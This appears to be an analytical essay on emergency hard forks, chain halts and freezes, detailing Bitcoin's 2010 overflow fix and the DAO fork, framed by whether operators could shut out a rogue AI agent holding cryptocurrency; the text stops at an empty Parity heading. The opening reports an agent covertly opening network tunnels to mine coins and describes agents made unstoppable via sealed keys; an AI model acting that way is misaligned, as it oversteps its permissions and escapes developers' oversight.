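# Emergency Hard Forks, Chain Halts and Freezes Against Specific Actors on Permissionless Networks

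## How a network with no owner can be changed, stopped or closed to one user

A blockchain is a record of payments. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add to it in batches called blocks. Bitcoin and Ethereum are permissionless networks, which anyone may use or help to run without an owner's approval. The people who run such networks have undone transactions, halted whole chains and shut out specific parties, usually after a theft, although supporters often describe the networks as impossible to stop or reverse.

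That history now bears on whether the people who run a blockchain could, and would, shut out a rogue AI agent that held coins and paid its bills there. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that runs, acquires resources and acts outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator.

Writers on AI agents tend to assume that nobody can close a permissionless network to one user. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that harm by an agent is unusually hard to stop on a blockchain because nobody can generally freeze an account or reverse a transaction. They mention an agent under development at Alibaba that opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for systems that nobody can shut down and that may hold their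 own wallets. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an agent that seals its keys inside protected hardware lasts as long as anyone keeps the chain running, and if it goes bankrupt, a stranger can revive it by sending it money.

All three works rely on a premise about blockchains that is open to doubt. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and found 130 in which somebody used an emergency power. The most common intervention paused a single application and left the underlying chain running, so the count is better evidence of how ordinary such powers have become than of whether a whole network would act.

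### What a signature does

A node is a computer that keeps a copy of the chain and checks each new block against a shared set of rules. Most nodes only check blocks, but some, called block producers, also decide which transactions enter the next block. On Bitcoin they are miners, who compete by using computing power on a mathematical search, a method known as proof of work. On many newer chains they are validators, who lock up coins as stake and take turns proposing blocks and voting on them.

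A user's coins sit at an address, which works like an account number. The address comes from a private key, a secret number that only the holder should know. The holder can sign a payment with the key, and every node can check the signature without learning the key. Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin*, proposed this as a way to pay someone online without a financial institution in between. Nodes check that the signature fits the address and that the address holds enough coins, but they don't check who the user is, as a bank would. Software that has the key can therefore make payments just as a person can.

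Block producers can leave out a user's transactions, but they cannot take the user's coins unless nodes run different rules. The Ethereum project's guide, *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, explains that even an attacker who dominates block production cannot drain someone else's account, because every node re-runs every transaction and rejects any without a valid signature.

A company that issues a token, as Tether and Circle do with their dollar-linked coins, can block an address within its own token without changing the chain. Marino and Juels count these freezes, along with the exchanges where people swap coins for ordinary money, among the remaining points of control, though they expect a capable agent to look for issuers and exchanges with lax checks.

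### Five ways to act

The mildest measure is for a block producer to leave the target's transactions out of its blocks. The producer needs no one else's consent, and other users notice nothing. If only some producers do this, the transactions are delayed until a willing producer includes them, and the target hardly notices if just one producer refuses. The target is excluded when enough producers also reject other producers' blocks that contain its transactions.

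*Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) argued that a majority of miners could censor transactions on Bitcoin but not on Ethereum. An Ethereum transaction may call a program that calls another, so a miner may have to run it to learn whether it touches a forbidden account, and an attacker can flood the miner with such transactions that take a lot of computation to run. The claim has not held up as a general rule, and the Ethereum project's guide now lists censorship among the powers of anyone with more than half the stake. The argument still has some force for payments to a banned address, which can be hidden inside other programs, but payments from one are easier to catch because each transaction reveals the account that signed it.

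Block producers can collectively refuse a specific user by running software with a freeze list, which rejects any transaction signed by a listed address. The target keeps its coins but can spend only those at unlisted addresses. Other users are unaffected, except for anyone the operators list by mistake and anyone the target was due to pay. If the list becomes a rule about which blocks are valid, it amounts to a soft fork, a change that forbids something formerly allowed, so that old software still accepts the new blocks. The security laboratory of the exchange Bybit (2025) examined 166 chains and found code for freezing funds in 16 of them. Elem and Talmon add, from the same study, that another 19 could gain the ability with fairly small changes. Roughly four in five chains fall in neither group, but this does not mean they could not build a freeze function.

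A halt stops block production, so nobody can transact, including the target. Borrowers cannot top up their loans, exchanges cannot pay out, and honest businesses have to wait too. A halt gives people time to respond, but the target keeps its funds and can move them again when the chain restarts, unless the operators have used the pause to install a freeze or an edit.

In a reorganisation, block producers replace recent blocks with a competing chain, which undoes every payment in the discarded blocks. This seriously hurts someone who stole coins an hour ago but is almost harmless to an agent that earned its coins last month, because the agent's coins return to its own address, where they were before the discarded blocks. Bystanders may be hurt more than the target. The Ethereum project's guide warns that exchanges and applications will already have acted on the undone payments, for instance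 by handing over cash, and that the resulting corrections would be hard to sort out fairly.

The most drastic measure is a hard fork with an irregular state change, because no other measure can take coins that the target has held all along. A hard fork is a rule change that old software rejects, so everyone must upgrade or end up on a separate chain. An irregular state change is an edit to balances that is written into the new software and needs no signature from the holder. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) uses the term in the formal record of the fork that Ethereum used to move the coins of The DAO, an investment fund that a thief had raided, into an account for refunds. That fork changed only the listed balances and left the rules of the system as they were.

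Ranking these measures by how far they depart from the ordinary rules gives a different order from ranking them by harm to bystanders. A halt stops every user from transacting but doesn't change who owns what. Editing one balance overrides the rule that funds move only with their owner's signature, though it may leave every other balance untouched. People who argue over an emergency often use different rankings, and "minimal intervention" can mean either harming the fewest people or departing least from the rules.

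### How many must agree

The share of power each measure needs depends on the chain's method for agreeing on blocks. Finality is the point after which the software treats a block as permanent.

| Aim | Proof of work, as on Bitcoin | Two-thirds voting, as on Cosmos chains | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one user out of every block | More than half of computing power | A third or more of stake, if the rest give way; more than two thirds otherwise | More than half of stake |
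| Stop the chain | No fixed share, as the remaining miners carry on | A third or more of stake | A third stops finality, but blocks continue |
| Undo recent blocks | More than half of computing power, with some chance below that | Operators must coordinate outside the voting software | More than half for short stretches; two thirds for final blocks |
| Edit a balance | New software that producers, exchanges and users adopt | The same | The same |

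On a proof-of-work chain, nodes follow the valid chain with the most computing work behind it. Bitcoin's developer guide, *Block Chain*, explains why a soft fork holds once a majority of computing power enforces it. The majority ignores any block that breaks the new rule and builds a stronger chain without it, and nodes that never upgraded accept that chain because it breaks none of the old rules. Fifty-one of a hundred equal miners can thus impose a freeze list on the other forty-nine. Miners cannot easily halt the chain, because if a third of them switched off their machines, the rest would still find blocks at two thirds of the usual pace until the network next lowered the difficulty of finding a block, which it adjusts every 2,016 blocks.

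In Cosmos, a family of chains that share the same voting software, a block counts only when validators with more than two thirds of the stake have signed it, according to Cosmos' *Byzantine Consensus Algorithm*. If 100 validators have equal stake, a block needs 67 signatures. Akash Network's *Consensus Layer* uses the same example for its own chain, a market for rented computing.

Suppose 100 validators take turns proposing blocks, and a block needs 67 votes to be confirmed. If one validator refuses to include the target's transactions, any of the other 99 can include them. If 33 refuse, and also vote against every block that includes the target, the remaining 67 can still confirm such blocks, but only if all of them stay online. If 34 refuse, the other 66 cannot confirm any block without them, so the 34 can stop the chain by not voting. They can also keep voting and reject only the blocks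 that contain the target's transactions. Up to 66 of every 100 proposals would then fail, and the chain would slow down until the majority excluded the target too. This works only while the 66 keep voting for the blocks that the 34 propose. If the 66 retaliate by withholding those votes, the chain stops. A group of 67 can exclude the target without the others' cooperation, since it can confirm blocks by itself and reject any it chooses.

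So stopping the chain for everyone takes about half as many validators as reliably shutting out one user. A frightened minority can halt the chain at once, while excluding one user takes either a large majority or a majority that gives in. A halt can also outlast its purpose. Cosmos' *The 4 Classes of Faults on Mainnet* notes that if the missing third does not come back, the community may have to remove those validators by hand and restart.

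If validators holding more than a third of Ethereum's stake stop participating, the network keeps adding blocks but cannot finalize them. To recover from a long stoppage, the software slowly reduces the inactive validators' stakes until the active validators hold two thirds of the total again.

None of these shares is enough to decide the outcome of a hard fork. Miners or validators who adopt an edited ledger produce blocks that old software rejects. If anyone keeps producing blocks under the old rules, the network splits into two chains, each with its own coin. The target loses its coins only on the edited chain, so the size of its loss depends on which of the two coins people will accept as money.

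*Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* (Ren Crypto Fish, Lee and Alden, 2024) attributes much of that decision to "economic nodes", meaning exchanges, payment processors, custodians and large merchants. These firms choose which software to run and which chain trades under the Bitcoin name. A miner's reward is worth very little on a chain that exchanges refuse to list. Wallet makers also matter, because a wallet that connects to old nodes shows its owner the old chain. Fund managers can have a say too. The prospectus of BlackRock's Bitcoin fund, the largest of its kind when the paper appeared, lets the sponsor decide which of two rival networks counts as Bitcoin.

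Agreement that broad takes time. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* puts the median time for a Bitcoin node to upgrade at about 40 weeks, and longer in recent years, but that figure is for routine releases, and people tend to act faster in an emergency. A hard fork need not split the chain if everyone switches together or if nobody mines under the old rules, as happened with a small change to Bitcoin in 2010.

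### Three views of the record

People who look at past interventions draw three different lessons from them.

One view is that a network's rules hold while they are easy to keep, but when a loss is large enough, people with savings in the coin will find a way around them. Elem and Talmon interpret the DAO fork this way, as a sign that governance overrides immutability when the stakes are high. If so, an AI agent would be safe only until it frightened enough holders. This view is hard to reconcile with a network that suffers a large loss and declines to use a workable remedy that is available.

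Another view is that a network must not judge its users. Its name for the ideal is credible neutrality, the principle that a network's rules should visibly favour or punish no particular party. This is a claim about what is right, and someone who holds it can grant that a majority has the power to exclude. The objection is to the precedent, and to the existence of a switch that others will later ask to use. Elem and Talmon try to put a price on that worry:

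Expected cost = C + Σ p(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

Here C is the standing cost of having the emergency power, p(h) the chance of an incident of type h, T the time needed to contain it, D(h) the damage per unit of time, and B the one-off disruption to bystanders. Suppose a theft would drain $1 million an hour and has a one in ten chance of happening. The expected loss is $50,000 if a small group acts in half an hour and $7.2 million if a vote takes three days. If the disruption is equal, the small group is the better choice unless giving it the power costs the network over $7.15 million more than having the slow procedure does. Elem and Talmon concede that nobody can measure C or B with much confidence. Someone who believes in neutrality would object to putting a price on it at all. The formula also uses the same B for a one-hour halt as for a three-day halt, which seems to understate the harm of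 long halts.

The last view is that only networks run by a few can act, because what matters is how many people must be reached. Across 52 well-documented interventions, Elem and Talmon found that small sets of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and collective votes took days to weeks. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations governed by token vote, likewise finds that legitimate collective authority may be too slow in a fast-moving failure, but adds that concentrated authority has its own dangers. The timings are limited evidence, because keyholders account for 38 of the 52 cases and collective votes for only five, and many of the 52 concern single applications. Stake thresholds also don't show how many people must act, since a third of the stake may belong to 34 strangers or to three companies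 that share a chat group. A widely spread network that shut out one party within hours would be strong evidence against this view. If the few people running a network could have acted but chose not to, that would be consistent with this view but would support the neutralists.

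## The view that a threatened network will act: Bitcoin in 2010 and Ethereum in 2016

People who expect a threatened network to act point out that its rules are written in software and hold because thousands of people choose to run it. Those people can install a different version once enough of them agree to.

Alex Van de Sande, a lead designer at the Ethereum Foundation, explained the reasoning to IBTimes in the summer of 2016, though he disliked where it led (*Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*). He said money has value because enough people believe that others will accept it. Anyone can therefore copy a chain, change the copy and call it the correct one, and the copy succeeds if people treat it as money. Van de Sande had opposed changing Ethereum's ledger because he thought it should not be technically possible, but he said the debate alone had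 shown that it was possible and always would be.

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's chief scientist at the time, drew a moral lesson from the same events. In the interview *Vitalik* (Naval, 2022), he said that people can believe in principles without giving them "an infinite amount of weight". In his experience, most purists eventually meet a case extreme enough to force a compromise, and they look worse for having sworn never to make one. On this view, someone can value the rule that only an owner's signature moves coins and still set it aside to undo a large theft.

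It is hard to dispute that people can change a network's rules. Predicting that they will do so when a loss is large enough is a bolder claim. Bitcoin in 2010 and Ethereum in 2016 both seem to support it, though the two networks faced quite different problems.

### Bitcoin, 15 August 2010

When Bitcoin was about nineteen months old, somebody sent a transaction that spent half a coin and created more than 184 billion coins. Bitcoin's design capped the supply at 21 million, and miners had produced around 3.7 million by then.

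The sender had found a flaw in how the software added amounts. Bitcoin software counts in units of a hundred-millionth of a coin and stores each amount as a signed 64-bit integer, whose maximum is 2^63 − 1, or about 9.22 × 10^18. A sum that exceeds this limit wraps round to the negative end of the range, which is called an integer overflow.

The transaction paid 92,233,720,368.54277039 coins to each of two addresses. In the software's own units, each payment was just below the limit, but the two together were far above it, so the computer stored their sum as the true total minus 2^64:

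2 × 9,223,372,036,854,277,039 − 2^64 = −997,538

That is about minus one hundredth of a coin. As Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* explains, nodes checked that neither payment was negative, and neither was. They also checked that the total paid out did not exceed the half a coin coming in, and a total of minus one hundredth passed. No check compared the payments with the 21 million cap, so every node running the current software accepted the transaction and the block that held it, number 74,638. Miners keep the difference between what goes into a transaction and what comes out as a fee, so the miner who found the block also gained slightly. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* puts the newly created part of that fee at 0.01 coins.

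The block's timestamp was 17:05 UTC. According to Bitcoin Institute's *The day 184 billion BTC was minted*, the developer Jeff Garzik raised the alarm on Bitcoin's main forum at 18:08, and Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, announced a repaired version, 0.3.10, at 23:48. The new software rejected any payment above 21 million coins and any transaction whose payments totaled more than that.

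People discussed the repair publicly as it happened. In *overflow bug SERIOUS*, the forum user lfm asked for a fix as soon as possible, and the developer Gavin Andresen posted a stopgap. Nakamoto asked miners to stop because every block they added to the faulty chain would make it harder for a corrected chain to overtake it. The user kencausey doubted that miners would listen, writing that the community was "just too big and distributed now" for quick voluntary action.

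The repair was a soft fork, so Nakamoto needed only a majority of mining power to adopt it. Old nodes would switch to the corrected chain automatically once it became longer than the other chain.

The corrected chain started nearly seven hours behind the faulty one. *Bitcoin Block 74,638*, a record on Blockchain.com, dates the replacement for the faulty block to 23:53:59, six minutes after the release. Users who upgraded also had to delete their copy of the chain and download it again. Nakamoto later explained in lfm's thread that there had been no time to write careful code to discard the bad blocks automatically. Even so, more than half of the nodes connected to Nakamoto's own were running the new version within about three hours of its release.

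The corrected chain took the lead at around block 74,691. Bitcoin Wiki puts this 53 blocks after the split, and BitMEX's *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks* puts it 51 blocks after. Bitcoin Institute dates it to about 09:00 on 16 August, some sixteen hours after the faulty block, but elsewhere describes the whole crisis as lasting "under 19 hours". Sixteen hours fits the timestamps better, because *Bitcoin Block 74,677* dates that block of the corrected chain to 06:13, and at the pace of the previous hours the chain would have reached block 74,691 at about 08:30.

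Most bystanders lost little, because payments from the faulty chain went back into the queue and were confirmed again on the corrected chain. Miners who had found blocks on the faulty chain lost their reward of 50 coins a block, roughly 2,500 coins in total. The sender lost the 184 billion coins and got the original half coin back. According to BitMEX, nobody has ever spent that half coin.

Nobody knows who sent the transaction. Bitcoin Institute rules out an accident, since the sender had to choose the amounts and build the transaction by hand, but the chain's records are consistent with theft, a demonstration or a test. The developers did not need to know who sent it, because their repair barred no address and would have stopped the same transaction from anyone.

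People still disagree about what to call the episode. In *Bitcoin value overflow incident just a deep reorg or a rollback* (2025), nflaig argues that it was more than a long reorganisation of the kind Bitcoin's rules already allow. Block 74,638 was valid under the software everyone was running, and miners built only on its chain for five or six hours. The repair included a temporary check that made upgraded nodes reject any block descended from it. nflaig writes from the Ethereum side of an old rivalry, but the facts support this reading, because the faulty chain would have stayed ahead if people had not changed the software.

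The episode therefore supports the view that social agreement takes precedence over code. Anyone who held that the code was the only rule would have had to accept the new coins, and nobody in lfm's thread proposed that. Users believed they had agreed to a limit of 21 million coins, and they changed the software when it failed to enforce that limit.

The response also depended on very few people. Bitcoin Institute describes one author with two helpers, no review process, and users who installed what the author released. Nakamoto tried to strengthen that position afterwards. In *Development of alert system*, posted as satoshi, Nakamoto described warnings that would spread through the network and could make the payment functions of older nodes return an error. Nakamoto would sign them with a private key "that only I have". In a later post, Nakamoto wrote that automated websites should stop trading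 in such an emergency until their administrators had investigated, though an operator could switch the feature off.

The Bitcoin Institute doubts that anyone could repeat the five-hour response of 2010. In 2018 developers found another bug that could have created coins from nothing. Several of them quietly coordinated a fix, released it as routine maintenance and explained it later. Nobody had exploited the bug, so the episode did not test whether Bitcoin's users would discard a day's blocks again.

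### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. It ran as a smart contract, a program stored on the chain that can hold coins and pay them out automatically. For each unit of ether, Ethereum's coin, investors received 100 DAO tokens, which they used to vote on what the fund should back. Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) reported in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* on 26 May that the fund had raised 11.5 million ether in three weeks. That was worth $150 million and was 16% of all ether in existence.

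They asked for a pause because the fund's voting rules gave investors reasons to vote against their real opinions. On 9 June the programmer Peter Vessenes published a post about a more urgent problem, a bug that affected many Ethereum contracts. On 12 June, five days before the theft began, Stephan Tual of Slock.it, the company that had built The DAO, published a post saying that the bug put no DAO funds at risk. Gerard's *The DAO* lists both posts.

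The thief used a feature meant to protect minority investors. An investor who disliked the majority's decisions could "split" from the fund and take a share of the ether into a smaller copy, called a child DAO. Osterrieder (2025) explains in *The DAO Fork* that the contract sent the ether before reducing the investor's recorded balance. Between those steps, it ran code that the investor controlled, and the thief's code triggered another split. If the recorded balance was 100 ether, the contract would send 100, then send another 100 because the record had not changed. By repeating this, the thief drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

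The thief could not yet spend the stolen coins, because every child DAO had an opening period in which nobody could withdraw. On 17 June, the day of the theft, Buterin (2016) calculated in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that this would hold the coins for about another 27 days. He also wrote that Ethereum itself was "perfectly safe", which was true because the network had executed the contract exactly as written. The fault was in one program that people had chosen to use, whereas Bitcoin's had been in the rules of the network.

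A group of friendly hackers then used the same bug to drain most of what was left, originally worth about $100 million, before anyone hostile could. Fortune (2016) described this as stealing the money back. By late June, most of the fund's ether was in two places, one controlled by the thief and the other by the rescuers, and the same waiting rules applied to both.

### The soft fork that failed

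Buterin first proposed a freeze, in which miners would reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. He stressed that there would be no rollback. The freeze was meant to hold the coins past the end of the waiting period while people decided what to do next.

Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* how miners would vote on the freeze. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and each block has a gas limit that miners can raise or lower slightly. Miners who supported the freeze would run version 1.4.8 of Geth, the Foundation's main node software, with an option that lowered the limit. Everyone else would keep it near 4.7 million, and miners who did not upgrade would count as opponents. The freeze would take effect if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, expected around 30 June. Upgraded miners would then enforce it even if they had voted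 against it.

The freeze covered every DAO, including those of investors who had split honestly, and only a few listed accounts could have moved funds. Szilágyi promised an update that would release those investors' DAOs, and stressed that miners could drop the freeze at any time.

Support was strong, but two days before the deadline Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer of Cornell University described a flaw in the plan on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016). When a transaction fails on Ethereum, the sender normally still pays for the computation it used. But under the freeze, a miner who had run a transaction that touched The DAO had to discard it along with its fee, because Ethereum's existing rules had no category for a transaction that failed for that reason.

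An attacker could therefore have written a program that did a million pointless calculations and then called the thief's child DAO. The attacker could have offered an enormous fee to make miners pick the program first, without having to pay it. Miners enforcing the freeze would have wasted their time and produced mostly empty blocks. Nobody could have stolen coins this way, but ordinary users would have struggled to get a payment through. The Cornell group thought the most likely attackers were people who had bet on a fall in the price of ether or wanted to sabotage a rival coin.

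The group considered having miners scan each program for the forbidden address, but an attacker could disguise it. It also considered limiting how much computation one transaction could use, or banning any address that sent a poisoned transaction. Both would have made an attack less effective without preventing it.

In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) confirmed the flaw for the Foundation the same day and advised people to vote against the freeze until somebody found a better solution. As far as the Foundation knew, nobody could retrieve the funds before 14 July, so there was still time to find one. Miners reversed their votes within hours, according to Hacking Distributed, and the price of ether fell 10%.

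The thief might also have bribed miners to break the freeze. IBTimes reported a suggestion that an attacker could offer them a bounty worth millions, and Paul Sztorc, a Bitcoin researcher, expected them to accept it. Buterin disagreed, arguing that a mining pool that broke the freeze would lose money unless the others joined it. The freeze never took effect, so neither prediction was tested.

A majority had been willing to freeze one set of coins, but the method for freezing them failed. The remaining choice was harsher, either to let the thief get away with the coins or to edit the ledger. Buterin and Sirer both saw some good in this outcome. A few large miners could have imposed the freeze on their own, whereas a hard fork also needs the support of exchanges, users and developers, which in Buterin's opinion made it "more democratic".

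### The hard fork at block 1,920,000

Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, published the Foundation's plan on 15 July and admitted that "no decision is the right one". According to Detrio's formal record of the fork, developers drew up a list of 116 addresses based on the state of the chain at block 1,880,000. The list covered The DAO, all its child DAOs, including the one that held the stolen ether, and the side account each kept for surplus funds. At the start of block 1,920,000, upgraded nodes would move all the ether at those addresses to a single refund contract.

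The refund contract was an ordinary program that its developers had placed on the chain more than 36,000 blocks before the fork, so anybody could inspect it in advance. Investors received one ether for every hundred DAO tokens they handed in, and the fund's curator would distribute whatever did not fit this formula. Upgraded nodes also required the words "dao-hard-fork" in each of the first ten blocks of the fork, so they could not follow the unedited chain by mistake.

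The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft and about a day before the 21 July deadline given in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners had followed it. The stolen coins were less than a third of that amount, and the rescuers had held most of the rest. Investors made 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours, by CoinDesk's count, and took out 43% of the money.

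Some miners kept using the unedited ledger, which became a separate network called Ethereum Classic, and the thief kept the stolen coins there. The edit is now a permanent part of Ethereum's rules. The Ethereum Foundation's current specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, still includes it because anyone who checks the chain from the beginning has to apply it at the same block.

### Was the coin vote a mandate?

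Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. The Foundation used a coin vote on a site called Carbonvote to decide whether Geth would follow the fork by default. According to a reader's comment under AVC's *Hard Forks*, holders voted by sending an empty transaction to one address for yes or another for no, and each vote counted in proportion to the ether the holder owned.

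The yes side won with about 87% of the vote, but Osterrieder notes that only 5.5% of all ether was used to vote. That was about 4.5 million ether out of 82 million, so the holders of less than 5% of the supply had voted for the fork. Around a quarter of the yes votes came from a single address.

That address matters less than it seems to, because the yes side would still have had about 84% without it. The low turnout is a more serious problem. If just 53% of the ether that wasn't voted had belonged to opponents, most ether would have been against the fork. The people who voted may also have been unrepresentative. The official count took place about a day after Wilcke's post, and the short notice favoured people who were already following the argument closely. Many of them had money in The DAO and were free to vote to get it back.

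Carbonvote decided Geth's default setting for the fork, and any operator could start Geth with an option that opposed it. Defaults have a strong effect because many people never change them, but the fork would have failed if miners and exchanges had ignored it. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022), a catalogue of methods for collective decisions, therefore overstates the vote's effect when it reports that Carbonvote "finalised" the fork.

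What people did with their machines is better evidence of consent, and 85% of miners followed the fork. But miners had a reason to follow it even if they disliked it, because mining on a chain that others abandon earns nothing of value. When the mining pool Ethpool polled its members, 65% of the computing power that voted was against the fork. The pool supported it anyway, and its operator explained that the other large pools were doing so and that members would otherwise risk their income. So some of the 85% followed the fork because they expected it to win. The coin vote probably helped create that expectation, because it gave everyone the same public signal a few days before they had to choose.

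*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork as an emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges, developers and users then ratified by adopting it. That fits the order of events better than the idea of a popular mandate. Developers chose the remedy, wrote it and set the date, and everyone else could accept or reject it. Unlike citizens who lose an ordinary election, those who rejected it could keep using the original chain, which survived as Ethereum Classic.

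Sirer defended the process at the time, telling IBTimes that the Foundation had mostly stayed out of the discussion and that developers were reacting to clear public feeling. Van de Sande worried about what a very rich minority or a very angry majority might do next with the same power, and had begun building better voting tools. Buterin said in 2022 that the decision had been right but that its handling was the least proud moment of his political career in Ethereum, because opponents of the fork felt that others saw them as friends of the thief.

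### How far the two cases go

Both cases show that the people who run a network can undo a transaction that its software had accepted, and that the network can prosper afterwards. They contradict the claim that blockchains are impossible to alter, but they are much weaker evidence that a network will act whenever the stakes are high, because four conditions helped both times.

Both networks were young. Ethereum was less than a year old, and Sirer argued for the fork partly on the grounds that undoing a mistake "in the early days of a system" would set no precedent.

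Few people had to agree on changes to the software. Bitcoin had one author. Ethereum had a larger group, but Buterin recalled in 2022 that in 2016 a change could be accepted and added to the software very quickly. By 2022 a proposal had to satisfy researchers first and then the core developers, who held a call every two weeks and accepted only what they all agreed on. Buterin added that his own influence had been shrinking every six months.

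In both cases many users shared the loss, but it was spread far more evenly on Bitcoin. The 184 billion new coins outnumbered the real ones by almost 50,000 to one, so every holder's coins could have become nearly worthless, and only the sender stood to gain. The thief on Ethereum took a little over 4% of all ether, and most holders would have kept all their coins if the network had done nothing. Critics from the Bitcoin community pointed out to IBTimes that Bitcoin had never changed its rules to rescue an application. The difference may explain why nobody defended the new bitcoins, while the DAO fork split the Ethereum community.

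Finally, the coins were still within reach when each network acted. The miners who had built on Bitcoin's faulty block only had to abandon a few hours of work. Ethereum's users took 33 days to agree on a remedy and carry it out, and they succeeded only because The DAO's own rules kept the thief from moving the coins for that long. Buterin called the case "very special and unique" for this reason. A thief usually controls the coins at once, and by the time anyone proposes a fork, they have passed to people who may have bought them in good faith.

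In both cases, people reversed a gain they considered illegitimate but did not act against the person who made it. Bitcoin's developers left the sender with half a coin and free to use the network. Ethereum's list named contracts, both hostile and friendly, and did not touch any ether that the thief held at an ordinary address. Shutting out a user who acquired its coins through ordinary business would be very different. A rogue AI agent that had recently stolen a fortune would resemble The DAO's thief, but an agent that earned its money by selling services would not resemble either precedent.

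Ethereum's users seem to have become more opposed to intervention after the fork. Three years later, The Defiant reported on a poll that asked how much ether would have to be at stake before people would support another fork. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63% said intervention is never acceptable, but more than a third named an amount that would change their minds. The question was hypothetical and the respondents were self-selected, so the result is a poor guide to what people would do with their own savings at risk.

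According to Buterin, nobody had breached Ethereum's ledger in the same way again by 2022. This is consistent with Sirer's prediction that the fork would set no precedent. It is evidence against reading the 2016 fork as proof that a large enough loss will always bring a rescue, unless a fork could not have repaired any of the large losses since then.

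## The view that a network must not judge its users: Ethereum Classic, Parity and Bybit

In November 2017, a bug locked up about 513,000 ether. Rescuing the coins would have been easier than the DAO rescue of 2016, because no thief held them and a small change to the software would have released them. Ethereum's users still left them locked. Many who defended that choice believe that a network must not judge its users. Opponents of the DAO fork had argued the same in the weeks after it.

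### The case for refusing

Those opponents had stayed on the unedited chain, Ethereum Classic. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, argued that their slogan, "code is law", describes how a chain behaves and does not defend theft, although it can sound as if it does. The law of gravity similarly describes how a piano falls, but a court can still convict the person who pushed it out of the window. The legal system likewise decides who was wronged by the events a chain records.

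Arvicco then imagined users taking over the courts' work. They would have to decide which transactions count as theft, and whether to tolerate a market that sells marijuana but close one that sells cocaine. They would need a body of law, a fair procedure and a way to appeal, and they have none of these. Arvicco thought an occasional exception would be even worse than a permanent court, because other victims could ask why they got no help and whether it depended on whom they knew. Lawyers could also cite the exception to demand further reversals.

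Neutralists worry about precedent partly because software that moves coins without a signature needs only a list of addresses, and it works equally well whether the list contains a thief, a dissident or a company that has lost a lawsuit. People can always write such software, so neutralists cannot promise that seizure is impossible, but they want to protect the shared expectation that nobody will try it. Once operators make one exception, they can no longer give every petitioner the same answer and have to explain why the next victim deserves less.

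In its declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) also argued that one coin should be as good as any other, and that this stops being true once a majority can decide that a particular holder's coins don't count. The signatories asked who could say what is right and wrong in a global community with many laws and customs. They agreed to change the software only to repair or improve the technology, and never to reverse a transaction "for any reason". Those two commitments can conflict. When Bitcoin's developers repaired a fault in the technology in 2010, as the first commitment allows, they also discarded several hours of transactions, which the second forbids.

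Buterin (2020), who had supported the DAO fork, gave the most careful version of the argument in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*. He treated credible neutrality as a test for rules. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes, while "Bob gets 1000 coins" fails even if Bob deserves them. The rules must be fair, and each user must be able to see that the others can see this too, because a user who expects the others to leave has a reason to leave first.

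Buterin advised keeping specific people out of the rules, making the rules public and simple, and changing them rarely. Someone who rewrites a rule after a theft knows exactly who will gain from it, unlike someone who writes a rule in advance. The DAO fork clearly breached these standards because it wrote 116 chosen addresses into Ethereum's rules a month after the theft.

But Buterin also rejected what he called "neutrality maximalism", the belief that people should not do anything they can't do with complete neutrality. He argued that rules must also solve problems people care about, and that an imperfect remedy may be acceptable for a while, preferably with a time limit. One of his examples of a neutral rule is a website that hides any post that five people flag. A freeze on every address that met a published condition might therefore pass his test, though a freeze on one named address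 would not.

The Ethereum Foundation (2026) took a firmer position in its March mandate. It wants no actor to be able to "selectively exclude valid use" and its developers to build without kill switches. It says it cannot force a hard fork and does not intervene in individual conflicts. The mandate's first principle gives users the final say over their assets and their "agents". This seems to protect software that acts for a user, but it leaves open the status of software that has escaped its user. The mandate also leaves room for exceptions, since the Foundation asks only that people not override the network's guarantees "lightly".

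### A chain where the thief kept the coins

According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), everyone who owned ether before block 1,920,000 now had the same amount on both the old chain and the new one. The Foundation put its own resources into the new chain. The old chain's coins needed buyers and miners to have any value. The exchange Poloniex listed them, and Kraken and Bitfinex soon followed. Ethereum Classic's anniversary history (2025) adds that miners, including some with no stake in The DAO, moved computing power to the old chain.

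The split also cost some bystanders money. The two chains used the same format for payments, so a signed payment on one was usually valid on the other. If someone sold 100 coins on the old chain, the buyer could copy the signed payment to the new chain and collect 100 coins there too. The declaration accused the Foundation of deliberately leaving out protection against this, at the expense of exchanges and thousands of users.

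By early September 2016 the old chain's coins were worth $119 million, making them the sixth-largest cryptocurrency. Morris (2016) reported in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum’s Epic Fail* that the thief still held about 5% of them, worth around $7 million, and could now sell some. The stolen ether had been worth more than $50 million on the day of the theft, so the fork cost the thief most of the money but not all of it. Editing a ledger to punish someone will probably have a similar result if enough people object.

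People who opposed the edit could leave without giving up their coins by staying on the old chain. They had to accept the thief as a large fellow holder, and some are still proud that they did. In *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, Burns (2025), who took part in the decision, calls it a moral commitment that was neither convenient nor popular.

### Parity: a rescue that nobody carried out

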